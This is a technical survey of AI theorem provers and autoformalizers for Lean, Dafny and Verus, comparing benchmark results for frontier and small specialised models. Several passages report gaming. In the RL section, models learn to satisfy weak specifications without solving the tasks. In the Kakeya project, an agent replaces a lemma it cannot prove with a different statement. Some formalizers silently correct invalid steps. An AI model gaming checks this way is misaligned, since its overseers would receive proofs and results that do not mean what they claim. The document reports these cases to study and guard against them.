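The formulas are long and deeply nested because a program generated them. More than 64% of Goedel's proofs degenerated into repetitive, meaningless steps. Sledgehammer, an older tool that passes goals to automatic provers, proved 18% of the same conditions in the proof assistant Isabelle, even though the researchers had selected conditions that similar provers fail to prove.

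In October 2026, Ganguly and colleagues reported that EasyProver, using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without extra training, had proved 588 of the 600 conditions, refuted nine and left three unresolved. Xu and colleagues had warned that bugs in their translation might make some conditions unprovable. The nine that EasyProver refuted are false, so at most 591 were provable.

The jump from 3% to 98% can't be credited to general training alone. Claude Fable 5 is much newer than the models in the original study, and it could run Lean, search for theorems and correct its mistakes.

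### How EasyProver works

EasyProver begins with one agent that can edit files, run Lean and start other agents. Each new agent gets an empty context and a private copy of the project. It may work on a lemma or on a different approach to the whole proof, and it can start more agents.

A subagent might fail dozens of times before it proves a lemma, but it can return only the lemma, so the parent agent doesn't have to read the failed attempts. If one subagent finds a counterexample, the parent can also change course while the others are still working. LEAP follows a fixed sequence of direct proof, planning and review, whereas EasyProver leaves these decisions to the model.

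Another tool tries many tactics on a goal at once and returns one that works. In one example, the successful tactic took about 30 tokens, while all the trials together produced about 30,000. Loading Mathlib takes tens of seconds, so EasyProver keeps it loaded in a pool of Lean servers, which can check code in about 0.2 seconds. The hardest proofs used more than 300 agents.

### AEGIS

Because EasyProver had solved nearly all the problems in existing benchmarks, Ganguly and colleagues built a harder one called AEGIS. An AI agent writes Rust solutions to problems from LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises, and Aeneas translates them into Lean. They keep a program only if the Rust version passes its tests and the Lean version gives the same outputs. This process yielded a usable program for 2,045 of 2,356 problems.

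A different agent then writes theorems about each program. The system freezes each statement before EasyProver sees it, so the prover cannot substitute an easier one. This process produced 11,533 candidate statements. The test used a sample of 2,000, which excluded statements written to be false and statements that random testing had already refuted.

EasyProver proved 1,054 statements, or 52.7%, when given 30 minutes for each. It proved 66.7% of the statements about easy LeetCode problems and 37.6% of those about hard ones. The difference between types of statement was even larger. EasyProver proved 84.1% of statements about edge cases, such as what the program does with an empty list, but only 31.0% of explicit contracts, which set out what the program requires and guarantees.

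In one failure, EasyProver ran out of time on a theorem about an ordinary merge sort. The theorem was only that the program would finish without an error on any list of 1 to 50,000 numbers, not that the output would be sorted. Aeneas translated the program's 66 lines of Rust into 328 lines of Lean with eight loops. A proof would have to show that every index stays within its array, that no sum overflows and that every loop ends.

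EasyProver neither proved nor refuted 943 of the statements. An AI agent wrote them all, so some of the unresolved ones may be false, but it is unclear how many. Ganguly and colleagues tested no other prover on AEGIS, so there is no score for a small one.

### Newer results on Rust

Translated Rust is sometimes easier to verify than this. VeriContest is a set of 1,007 competitive programming problems with Rust solutions and specifications that experts have reviewed. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Aeneas to turn these into 1,325 Lean theorems, and agents running Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them. The agents had up to three hours per theorem, but nine in ten proofs took less than nine minutes.

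VeriContest already had a proof in another language for every program, so its theorems were very likely true. The agents could also consult worked examples and earlier accepted proofs. These advantages may explain much of the difference from AEGIS.

Serbanuta and colleagues also gave ten of the theorems to nine models at several levels of reasoning effort. The table shows how many theorems four of the models proved. (Haiku 4.5 tried only eight or nine at each setting.)

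| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ten theorems is a small sample, but cheap models also did well in a larger run. GPT-6 Luna tried all 1,325 theorems at its second-highest effort setting and proved 1,146, or 86%. Opus 5.5 proved the remaining 179. So this work no longer requires the strongest general model. Luna and Haiku are general models of undisclosed size, though, and the study didn't include a small open prover.

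Ho and colleagues verified a much larger body of code, 16,680 lines of Rust from SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows. Some of it is experimental code that Microsoft doesn't ship. Frontier models, mostly Claude Opus 4.6, wrote about 125,000 lines of Lean proof for some 5,100 theorems. Of three models tried on seven especially hard proofs, only Opus 5 finished them all, each within a single session.

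The work also uncovered bugs. One function in code for the encryption scheme FrodoKEM was supposed to return 255 if two arrays were equal and 0 if they differed. It combined all the differences into one 16-bit number, subtracted 1 and shifted the result right by 8 bits instead of 16. A combined difference of 512 therefore gave 1 instead of 0. The mistake could make the program's output depend on a secret when it should have rejected the input.

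Proofs of under 100 lines make up more than half of the SymCrypt proof text, and only 14 proofs exceed 500 lines. Goedel-Code-Prover-8B's proofs of textbook programs averaged 154 lines, so length alone wouldn't keep a small prover from doing much of this work. Ho and colleagues used only frontier models, so their results don't show whether a small prover could handle the unfamiliar definitions.

These guarantees depend on both Lean's kernel and Aeneas's translation of Rust being correct. Ho and colleagues also rely on axioms to describe some processor instructions. Serbanuta and colleagues tested their translations on 19,555 inputs and found no disagreement with the Rust programs.

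### Dafny

Dafny, one of the languages in AlgoVeri, leaves most of the proof to its solver. For a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n, the main hint the programmer must supply is a one-line invariant, and the solver does the algebra.

DafnyBench has 782 verified Dafny programs with their hints removed. A model must put back enough hints for Dafny to verify each program. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) fine-tuned small Qwen models for this task and ran them in a repair loop. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) adapted the AxProverBase loop for Dafny and used it with frontier models.

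| System | Model | Budget | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| dafny-annotator | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | Not given | 50.6% |
| DafnyPro | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 5 attempts | 68% of 197 held-out programs |
| DafnyPro | Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 5 attempts | 69.5% of the same 197 |
| No repair loop | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 attempt | 68.5% |
| DafnyPro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 attempts | 86.2% |
| AxDafny | GPT-5.5, medium effort | Up to 20 attempts | 88.9% |
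| AxDafny | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Up to 20 attempts | 92.7% |

The fine-tuned 7B model did about as well in five attempts as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in one. With five attempts in AxDafny, however, Gemini exceeded 85%, so the small models were still well behind with a similar number of attempts. The small models also relied on larger ones for training, since their 31,000 training examples came from attempts by Claude. The original programs came from the internet, so the missing hints may have been in the training data of any of these models.

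Writing both the program and the hints is harder than writing the hints alone. AxDafny solved 56.4% of 250 competition problems translated into Dafny, and 28% of the hard ones.

Reinforcement learning that uses Dafny's verification result as the reward can also teach models to satisfy weak specifications without solving the intended problems. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained open models to write verified programs, and the success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to do this. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model revise its work, training raised the success rate from 9.7% to a more credible 31.1%.

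### Verus

Verus applies the same approach to Rust, and the best result for a fairly small model on real systems uses it. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* describes a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B trained on 6.9 million synthetic programs with Verus proofs, plus 4,557 examples from Claude Sonnet 4.5's work as a coding agent. The table compares this model with Sonnet 4.5, allowing each up to 600 outputs per task. Neither ran as an agent in the test, but both could revise proofs after seeing errors.

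| Model | 150 small programs | 560 tasks from real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, no Verus training | 14% | 19% |
| Trained on synthetic programs only | 84% | 20% |
| Trained on Sonnet's examples only | 58% | 41% |
| Trained on both | 83% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 54% |

Training on the synthetic programs alone was enough for small programs but hardly helped on real systems. Adding them to Sonnet's examples raised the score on real systems from 41% to 49%, though a few thousand examples from a frontier model still made more difference than millions of synthetic ones. Some of Sonnet's examples came from other real systems, so their subject matter may have helped as much as the quality of their reasoning.

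The five-point gap on real systems may understate Sonnet's lead. The researchers dropped 47 tasks that were too long for Qwen and counted them as failures, which would hide any advantage Sonnet had on them. Long programs also require a model to find the right definitions in other files. *KVerus* (2026) describes a system that retrieves these definitions automatically. The system succeeded on 51.0% of tasks in repository-level benchmarks and verified 23 previously unverified functions in CortenMM, a memory manager.

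A solver alone does not seem to close the gap between small and frontier models. The untrained Qwen model had the same solver as Sonnet and still scored 35 points lower on real systems. On AlgoVeri, Gemini 3 Flash was barely ahead of GPT-OSS-120B in Lean but well ahead in Dafny, perhaps because Lean was too hard for both. Specialized training seems to matter more, and it has worked in Lean too. Li and colleagues chose Lean for Goedel-Code-Prover partly because it displays the remaining goals, which helps a model search for a proof step by step.

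The general models in these tests are also old by now. Serbanuta and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the 50 VeriContest problems with the longest Verus proofs, and it solved 49 within ten rounds, though the published proofs may have been in its training data. It had also proved all the corresponding Lean theorems available for comparison, so Verus's solver made little difference to what this model could prove.

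### Searching public code for bugs

Mistral AI tested Leanstral 1.5, its open model specialized for Lean, on 57 public code repositories. Aeneas translated the Rust code into Lean. Leanstral inferred the programmer's intent from the code and wrote properties that the code should satisfy. It then tried four times to prove each property and, if every attempt failed, tried four times to prove the negation.

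One bug was in varinteger, a library that stores whole numbers compactly. A decoding function added 1 to its input, which overflowed when the input was the largest 64-bit number. Depending on the compiler settings, the program would crash or silently return a wrong value. Ordinary tests could easily miss the bug because only one of about 18 quintillion possible inputs triggers it.

Leanstral found 47 violated properties. Eleven pointed to real bugs, five of which had not been reported on GitHub. The other 36 did not, probably because Leanstral had inferred the programmer's intent incorrectly. The real bugs are good evidence that an open, specialized model can do useful verification work outside benchmarks, although Mistral AI doesn't say how many properties Leanstral proved or how many bugs it missed.

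## Writing the statement to be proved

Most of the provers discussed so far were given a formal statement to prove. Writing the statement is a separate task, and mistakes in it are harder to catch, because the kernel can reject a bad proof but not a well-formed statement with the wrong meaning.

Here is a sorting program with a specification that leaves something out:

```lean
def mySort (xs : List Int) : List Int := []

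theorem mySort_correct (xs : List Int) :
    (mySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The specification requires only that the output be in order. The program ignores its input and returns the empty list, which has no elements to be out of order, so a one-line proof is enough. The missing clause is `(mySort xs).Perm xs`, which requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input. Weaker clauses would still allow incorrect programs. If the output only had to be as long as the input, a program could return [0, 0, 0] for [3, 1, 2]. If it only had to contain the same values, however many times, a program could return [1, 2] for [2, 1, 2].

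Mathematical statements can go wrong in the same way. *Sage* (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues, 2026) discusses problems that ask for every solution, such as all pairs of integers with x³ + y³ = (x + y)². A natural translation is that there is a set S containing exactly the pairs that satisfy the equation. A prover can then prove the theorem without finding any pairs, by defining S as the set of pairs that satisfy the equation.

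### Small formalizers and frontier models

Models trained for autoformalization are also called formalizers. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them with general models on 227 statements from four university textbooks. It counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10. Only GPT-5.2 scored the translations from the two newest models.

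| System | Compiled | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Herald | 21.6% | 10.1% |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B | 33.6% | 12.4% |
| StepFun-Formalizer | 20.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.6% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.2 as an agent, with Lean and search | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.0% | 83.3% |

All the systems except the agent had one attempt and no tools. (Kimina's and StepFun's results cover 217 of the statements.)

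The judges seem fairly reliable on textbook statements. On 59 translations by Harmonic's Aristotle, their verdict matched the majority of three human reviewers 54 times. They were more likely to reject a good translation than to accept a bad one, and this mattered most for the newest models. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 that had compiled. Zhang and colleagues had Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol review these, and only four turned out to contain real errors. Opus was partly reviewing its own work, but Lean also proved that GPT-5.2 had graded equivalent statements differently in nine cases. The true success rates of Astra and Opus 5.5 are therefore probably above 83%, although both models may have seen the textbooks in training.

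Much of the frontier models' lead comes from being newer. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were only modestly ahead of the small formalizers, and the study includes no small formalizer as recent as GPT-6 Astra. Many of the small models' failures also came from writing invalid Lean. Of the translations that compiled, the judges accepted 68% of StepFun's and 37% of Kimina's, compared with 88% of GPT-6 Astra's.

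Lean's error messages improve compilation more than faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues ran the GPT-5.2 agent with every combination of its tools. On average, access to Lean's errors raised the share of statements that compiled by 49 points but the share judged faithful by only 27. A model can remove an error by changing the theorem's meaning. The agent could also ask Herald for a first draft, but this made no measurable difference to faithfulness.

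*AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) used harder material, 771 theorems with no public Lean version. Most came from the library of another proof assistant, Mizar. Two frontier models each compared the Lean statement with the Mizar original. Each also compared an English translation of the Lean statement with the English source. A statement passed only if all four comparisons succeeded. The table shows the share of theorems for which at least one of four attempts passed, whether or not the proof was complete.

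| System | Algebra | Logic and foundations | Number theory | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B | 3.5% | 1.1% | 26.0% | 4.9% |
| StepFun-Formalizer-7B | 5.5% | 1.5% | 26.0% | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.0% | 17.0% | 40.0% | 23.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.5% | 21.4% | 38.0% | 25.2% |
| AIProver | 50.0% | 24.6% | 85.0% | 39.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 54.5% | 33.3% | 57.0% | 41.9% |

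The small formalizers were closest to the frontier models in number theory, which is common in competition mathematics, but they almost never succeeded in logic and foundations. Small provers showed a similar pattern, doing much worse with unfamiliar definitions.

AIProver, a specialist built from Mistral's open Leanstral 1.5, did nearly as well as Opus 5 in Claude Code. Jana and colleagues trained it with a reward for writing statements logically equivalent to a reference, and they adapted its scaffold to the model. AIProver is not a small model, and it had an advantage because its training set included other Mizar theorems. But its score suggests that a specialist can learn to write faithful statements if its training rewards them.

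### Size and silent corrections

Parameter count alone seems to matter little among formalizers. *ReForm* (2025) tested the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Goedel-Formalizer-V2 on four sets of problems. With Qwen3-235B as the judge, the smaller version averaged 49.5% and the larger 50.1%.

Hirtz and colleagues compared the 32B version of Goedel-Formalizer-V2 with Qwen3.6-27B, a slightly smaller general model, on 175 Olympiad problems that nobody had yet translated into Lean. With four attempts, Goedel-Formalizer-V2 succeeded on 19.4% and Qwen on 33.1%. Qwen's score rose to 87.4% in their Sage scaffold, which checks each draft for Lean errors and for missing, altered or extra conditions, then has the model revise it for up to ten rounds. The judge, another model of similar size called Gemma 4 31B, had to approve a translation four times out of four. The result shows that careful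 translation of competition problems doesn't require a frontier model. Because Sage used far more computation than the formalizer, its higher score isn't evidence that general models are inherently better.

A formalizer trained to supply problems for a prover may also learn to guess answers. When a problem asks for a number, the Lean statement usually has to include the answer, and a wrong guess makes the statement false. Goedel-Formalizer-V2 inserted an answer into 56.2% of its translations of 300 competition problems, although it had not seen the solutions.

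*FaithformBench* (2026) tests translations of individual steps in a mathematical argument, including invalid steps. Goedel's 8B formalizer often seemed to correct an invalid step silently while translating it. This would be useful for producing provable training problems, but when the goal is to check someone's reasoning, it hides the errors the check is meant to find. A formalizer that does this could also hide a mistake in a user's requirements by translating them into a more sensible statement, which is then proved instead.

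### Specifications for programs

For programs, the statement to be proved usually starts as an English description of what a function should do. CLEVER tests specification writing by requiring a proof that the specification is equivalent to a hidden reference specification. The best system in 2025 succeeded on 3 of the 161 tasks.

Sosso and colleagues gave three newer agents one attempt per task, along with written guidelines and examples of the function's behaviour. Because many of CLEVER's references are faulty, the table also gives results for the 80 tasks whose references and helper definitions are sound.

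| Model | Valid, of 161 | Proved equivalent, of 161 | Valid, of 80 sound | Proved equivalent, of 80 sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 157 | 56 | 76 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 140 | 56 | 67 | 55 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 123 | 42 | 57 | 41 |

"Valid" means the specification is a defensible reading of the English. Each agent judged its own specifications, so these figures may be too high, though Sosso and colleagues also inspected Claude's.

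Even on sound tasks, 20 of Claude's valid specifications had no proof of equivalence, mostly because the English allowed more than one reading. When asked to write every defensible reading of the 105 tasks without a match, Claude wrote 290 specifications, and only 15 of them, covering 11 tasks, matched the reference. For example, a description may not say what a function should do with an empty list, and a better translator can't resolve this without asking the user.

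VERINA scores specifications more loosely. A generated specification should accept every correct output and nothing else. An AI prover tries to establish this by comparing the specification with a reference, but it can rarely determine whether the specification meets that standard, so the score depends mostly on test cases and random testing.

Sosso and colleagues did not test a small specialized model at writing specifications, and Goedel-Code-Prover-8B only proves specifications it is given. The closest evidence comes from Leanstral 1.5's search for bugs in public code, where most of the violated properties it had written did not correspond to real bugs. But incorrect properties are probably overrepresented among the violated ones, so this result doesn't give Leanstral's overall error rate.

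### Ways to check a statement

One way to check a Lean statement is to translate it back into words and compare the result with the original. This can reveal a missing condition, but it may miss an error caused by a definition. One textbook theorem used by Zhang and colleagues is that a nonempty set of n × n matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The Lean translation looked the same, but Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition without containing the identity. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the Lean directly with the English and still gave the translation 10 out of 10.

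For programs, people can test a specification on examples, but the examples need to include wrong outputs. The faulty sorting specification correctly accepts [1, 2, 3] as the output for [3, 1, 2]. Only a test with a wrong output, such as the empty list, exposes the problem. Zhao and colleagues point out that a clause about infinitely many values has to be simplified before a computer can test it, and that this may weaken the clause.

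For some of its hardest tasks, AlgoVeri proves that each clause of the specification can be satisfied and shows that removing any clause would admit unwanted behaviour. These checks identify contradictory and redundant clauses, but they can't detect missing ones.

Trying to prove the negation catches false statements, including the matrix theorem. A prover can also look for a contradiction among the hypotheses, since anything follows from a contradiction. Neither method helps with the sorting specification, because the theorem is true and has no hypotheses.

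If a trusted formal version already exists, a prover can try to show that it and the new statement imply each other. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SemantEq* that statements with different meanings can pass this test, because any two theorems are logically equivalent once both have proofs. For example, "5 is prime" is equivalent to "√2 is irrational". Under two of the four prompts they tried, a language model proved both directions for about two in five pairs of statements that differed in meaning. A stronger prover makes this problem worse because it can prove more of these equivalences.

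One solution compares a translation with a reference statement and accepts only proofs that turn one into the other through a fixed set of steps, such as rearranging the logic or applying an equation from Mathlib. On a standard set of labelled pairs, this restricted search accepted 65.6% of the correct pairs and none of the wrong ones. It would still accept a translation that copied a mistake in the reference.

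Human review can catch any of these errors, but it is slow and reviewers disagree. Zhang and colleagues' three reviewers scored the matrix theorem 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. A majority also accepted at least three translations that Lean later showed to be unfaithful. One assumed that a series converged absolutely, an assumption the textbook did not make. An extra assumption like this makes a theorem weaker without making it false, so trying to prove the negation wouldn't reveal the error either.

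Numina's formalization of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, a result about sets that contain a line segment in every direction, shows how such errors arise. Asher and colleagues report that an agent, unable to prove one lemma, replaced it with a stronger statement that was not provable. A mathematician noticed the change during review. People later found three similar errors, including a hypothesis that nothing could satisfy. Numina then had reviewing agents look for counterexamples and impossible hypotheses. The finished project has about 650,000 lines of Lean, far more than anyone is likely to read closely.

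AI judges are faster than people, but they may be much less reliable on long statements. *SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a panel of three frontier models on formalizations of postgraduate and research mathematics, many with several conclusions and their own definitions. Judged against expert verdicts, the panel accepted only 9% of the faithful statements, and fewer than a quarter of the statements it accepted were faithful. Han and colleagues got much better results by breaking each intended theorem into simpler consequences and having Lean check the generated statement against them. All the statements that passed were faithful, and 93% of the faithful ones passed, but experts first had to approve a correct formal version of every theorem.

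### The gap compared with proving

Small specialized models are behind frontier models at writing mathematical statements, but it is unclear whether they are further behind than at proving. On the textbook statements, GPT-5.2 scored about 1.4 times as high as the best small formalizer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about twice as high. At filling gaps in real Lean projects, the leading closed models scored about 1.2 to 1.8 times as high as Goedel-Prover-V2-32B. These leads are similar, but the tests are too different for a precise comparison.

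The gap on the Mizar theorems is wider, with the frontier models scoring at least four times as high as the small formalizers, but those models are also newer. The question can't be settled with ShadowBench because it also requires a proof. Small specialized systems and frontier models without tools all scored zero there, and the best agent scored 11.2%. None of these studies compares a small specialized system with a frontier model on program specifications.

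Repeated attempts are worth less when writing statements than when proving them. A prover that succeeds once in a hundred attempts can still be useful, because Lean identifies the successful proof. Goedel-Formalizer-V2's success rate on the untranslated Olympiad problems rose from 10.3% with one attempt to 19.4% with four, but someone still has to work out which of the four statements, if any, is faithful. Sage's automatic judge could do some of this work. It was right on 88.8% of 3,752 labelled examples from a public dataset, but it agreed with experts on only 71.1% of 45 drafts chosen to include many hidden errors.

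## Systems in which a large model plans and a small one proves

Once a problem has been stated formally, a system must find an argument and write it in Lean. In 2025, general models were far better than small provers at finding arguments but worse at writing Lean. *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which general models solved about 83% of PutnamBench problems in ordinary language, while the best public prover had formally proved 13%. But on the easier miniF2F problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote valid Lean proofs for only 49.1% with 16,384 attempts per problem, while Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved 74.6% with four.

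Several groups therefore have a general model write an informal proof and break it into lemmas, and a small prover prove each lemma. DeepSeek's researchers had divided the work this way to make training data for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, whereas the later systems do so on every new problem.

### How Hilbert works

Hilbert, from Apple and UC San Diego, first gives Goedel-Prover-V2-32B four attempts at the whole theorem. If all four fail, Gemini 2.5 Pro searches Mathlib, writes an informal proof and, as in LEAP, turns it into a Lean sketch with unproved lemmas.

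The small prover then gets four attempts at each lemma. It goes first because it takes less compute to run, and because a proof also shows that the lemma is true. Gemini then examines the unproved lemmas and revises the sketch if one looks false. Otherwise it tries to write a short proof itself. If a failed proof runs past 30 lines, Hilbert splits the lemma by repeating the whole procedure on it, up to five levels deep.

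One miniF2F problem asks for a proof that if n is a positive integer and 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n is an integer, then n = 42. DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter prover had failed on it in more than 8,000 attempts. Hilbert solved it with one round of splitting, and the main lemmas were:

1. The sum equals (41n + 42)/(42n).
2. 42n divides 41n + 42.
3. If 41n + 42 = k × 42n, then k = 1.

The third lemma holds because k ≥ 2 would require 84n ≤ 41n + 42, which is false for every positive n. Setting k = 1 then gives n = 42.

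### How much depends on the planner

Hilbert scored 70.0% on PutnamBench and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B alone scored 13.4%, but they used very unequal amounts of computation. Varambally and colleagues retried problems many times to reach 70% and did not track the computation. When they allowed one run per problem, Hilbert solved 55.9%. Its successful proofs took about 5,350 model calls on average, though half took 817 or fewer. About three-quarters of the calls went to Gemini, so the large model did much more than outline the proofs.

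The table shows what happened when they changed the planner or the prover.

| Planner | Prover | miniF2F | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 74.6% (4 attempts) | 13.4% (184 attempts) |
| gpt-oss-120b | Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 90.8% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 94.7% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 99.2% | 55.9% (one run), 70.0% (many retries) |
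| None | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 61.3% (4 attempts) | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 96.7% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 98.4% | Not tested |

On miniF2F, the choice of prover made little difference when Gemini did the planning. The two provers were 13 points apart on their own but less than one point apart with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the 7B prover scored higher with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hilbert also reached comparable scores without letting Gemini prove lemmas, although it had to split the problems more finely. A small prover can apparently do all the proving on school competition problems if the planner makes the lemmas easy enough.

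Hilbert's results on PutnamBench depended heavily on the planner. With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the planner, Hilbert did no better than the prover alone. In 497 of its 571 failures, gpt-oss-120b never produced a usable sketch, which left the prover with little to do. Only six failures occurred at the lemma-proving stage. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the planner, that stage accounted for 45% of failures, the largest share.

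### What specialized provers lose

*Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving* (Liang, Song et al., 2025) argues that the division is necessary because training on formal proofs damages a model's mathematical reasoning. The paper compares a distilled 7B Kimina prover with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the general mathematics model the prover was trained from, on ordinary questions that both answered without writing Lean.

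| Test | Before proof training | After proof training |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, 1 attempt | 83.6% | 78.7% |
| AIME 2024, 1 attempt | 16.7% | 11.0% |
| AIME 2024, 8 attempts | 43.3% | 32.0% |
| AIME 2024, 16 attempts | 46.7% | 40.9% |

The prover did worse throughout, but the AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the single-attempt drop there amounts to fewer than two problems. Liang and colleagues blame the worse results on reinforcement learning that rewards only accepted proofs. Their comparison can't isolate that cause, because the small Kimina model learned from a larger model's outputs.

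They also describe what the loss looks like in practice. Problem 1 of the 2019 Olympiad asks for all functions f on the integers with

f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b))

for all a and b. Gemini 2.5 Pro set a = 0 to get f(f(x)) = 2f(x) + f(0), and b = 0 to get f(2x) = 2f(x) − f(0). Together these give f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) − f(0), so f has the form cx + f(0), and substituting this back shows that c is 0 or 2. DeepSeek's 671B prover instead substituted many values into the equation and handed the results to automatic tactics, or guessed the final formula without a reason. The comparison rests on three attempts by the prover, so it mainly illustrates a habit.

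Experts who graded the informal proofs for FATE-H saw a similar gap. Jiang and colleagues report scores of 71% for the general model DeepSeek-R1, 48% for Goedel-Prover-V2, 39% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 35% for Kimina-Prover. R1 could sometimes find and repair the flaw in a failed argument, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2 tended to start over or to write that it was changing approach without changing the logic.

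DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did about as well at repair as DeepSeek-V3, a general model with the same base that is not especially good at it either. Its specialized training may therefore have failed to teach the skill rather than destroyed it. The evidence that specialists lose the ability to repair is fairly weak, though they are clearly worse at informal reasoning.

### What separating the jobs gained

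Liang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro propose lemmas as Lean statements and gave DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B up to 128 attempts to prove each one. They then supplied the proved lemmas for the final attempt at the theorem. They had intended to use the small prover for that step too, but it tended to ignore the lemmas and start from scratch, so they used OpenAI's o3 and Gemini instead.

The system solved five non-geometry Olympiad problems from 2000 to 2024, a set on which no open prover had any reported success. The study gives no total for the problems attempted, so the result shows that the method can work but not how often.

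The system most often failed because the small prover couldn't prove a lemma. One example is the first problem of the 2024 Olympiad, which concerns real numbers a for which ⌊a⌋ + ⌊2a⌋ + … + ⌊na⌋ is divisible by n for every positive integer n (⌊x⌋ is x rounded down). The task is to show that a has this property exactly when it is an even integer. The system proved that even integers have the property. It also proved that subtracting an even integer from a preserves the property, which reduces the problem to numbers between −1 and 1. The only lemma it couldn't prove was that 0 is the only number in that range with the property. When the researchers proved such lemmas by hand or assumed them, the system finished significantly more problems.

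### A small planner

A system would not need a large model if a small one could also do the planning. *Prover Agent* (Baba, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tried this with an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 as the planner. The planner can propose lemmas that are not steps of a finished plan. For example, to prove that n² + an is even whenever a is odd, it might propose the special cases a = 1 and a = 3, whose proofs may suggest a general method.

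With Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, the system solved 84.4% of miniF2F after 50 attempts guided by informal proofs. Another 50 attempts that used Lean's error messages raised this to 85.7%, and a further 160 that involved lemmas raised it to 86.5%. The prover alone solved 85.2% with 256 attempts, about three problems fewer than the system solved with 260. Dividing the attempts between Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and DeepSeek's 7B prover raised the score to 88.1%.

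On PutnamBench, Prover Agent solved 25 of 659 problems with 110 attempts, and Goedel-Prover-V2-8B alone solved 22 with 128. Lemmas raised Prover Agent's total from 20 to 25, but this gain is tiny compared with what Gemini added to Hilbert. The small gain is consistent with the result with gpt-oss-120b and shows that university problems require a strong planner.

### Goedel-Architect

Goedel-Architect, released in June 2026, keeps the jobs separate but gives them all to one general model, the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion for each token. The system starts with a blueprint, a Lean file that states every definition and lemma and lists which of the others each proof may use (Chung, Cai and colleagues, *Goedel-Architect*, 2026). Separate copies of the model then work on the lemmas in parallel, with access to Lean and a Mathlib search tool.

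When the prover fails on a lemma, it reports that it has proved the negation, that the lemma is likely false, or that the lemma is likely true but too hard. In the last case, it also suggests smaller lemmas. The large model then revises the whole blueprint and keeps the proofs that still apply. Hilbert instead splits one failed lemma at a time, so it can spend a long time on a bad plan.

On a 1971 Putnam problem, the blueprint included the claim that every non-decreasing function f from the natural numbers to the integers with f(xy) = f(x)f(y) is a power function. The prover refuted it with the function that is always 0. The next blueprint added the condition f(1) = 1, which excludes that function. False lemmas like this one appeared in 292 of the 672 PutnamBench problems.

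The first blueprints led to 200 solved problems, and 16 rounds of revision raised the total to 508, or 75.6%. When the system could also base its blueprints on informal proofs written by versions of DeepSeek V4, and had up to four runs per problem, it solved 597, or 88.8%. Some of the 89 extra problems may have come from the additional runs.

The researchers tried to separate the two effects on nine difficult problems from miniF2F and recent contests. The system failed on all nine without guidance, in 4 to 12 runs each, but solved them all in a similar number of runs when given informal proofs by Gemini 3.1 Pro. This contrast is exaggerated because the researchers chose problems that the system had failed to solve without help. Even so, the successes suggest that a stronger model's plan can still help when a cheaper general model writes the Lean code.

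### Whether the small prover still earns its place

Goedel-Architect uses no specialized prover, yet its unguided score is higher than Hilbert's best. Requena and colleagues' much simpler AxProverBase, using only Claude Opus 4.5, also came within about a point of Hilbert's single-run score. Both systems use newer general models than Hilbert did, so their results show that a small prover is unnecessary for such scores, but it may still have contributed to Hilbert's.

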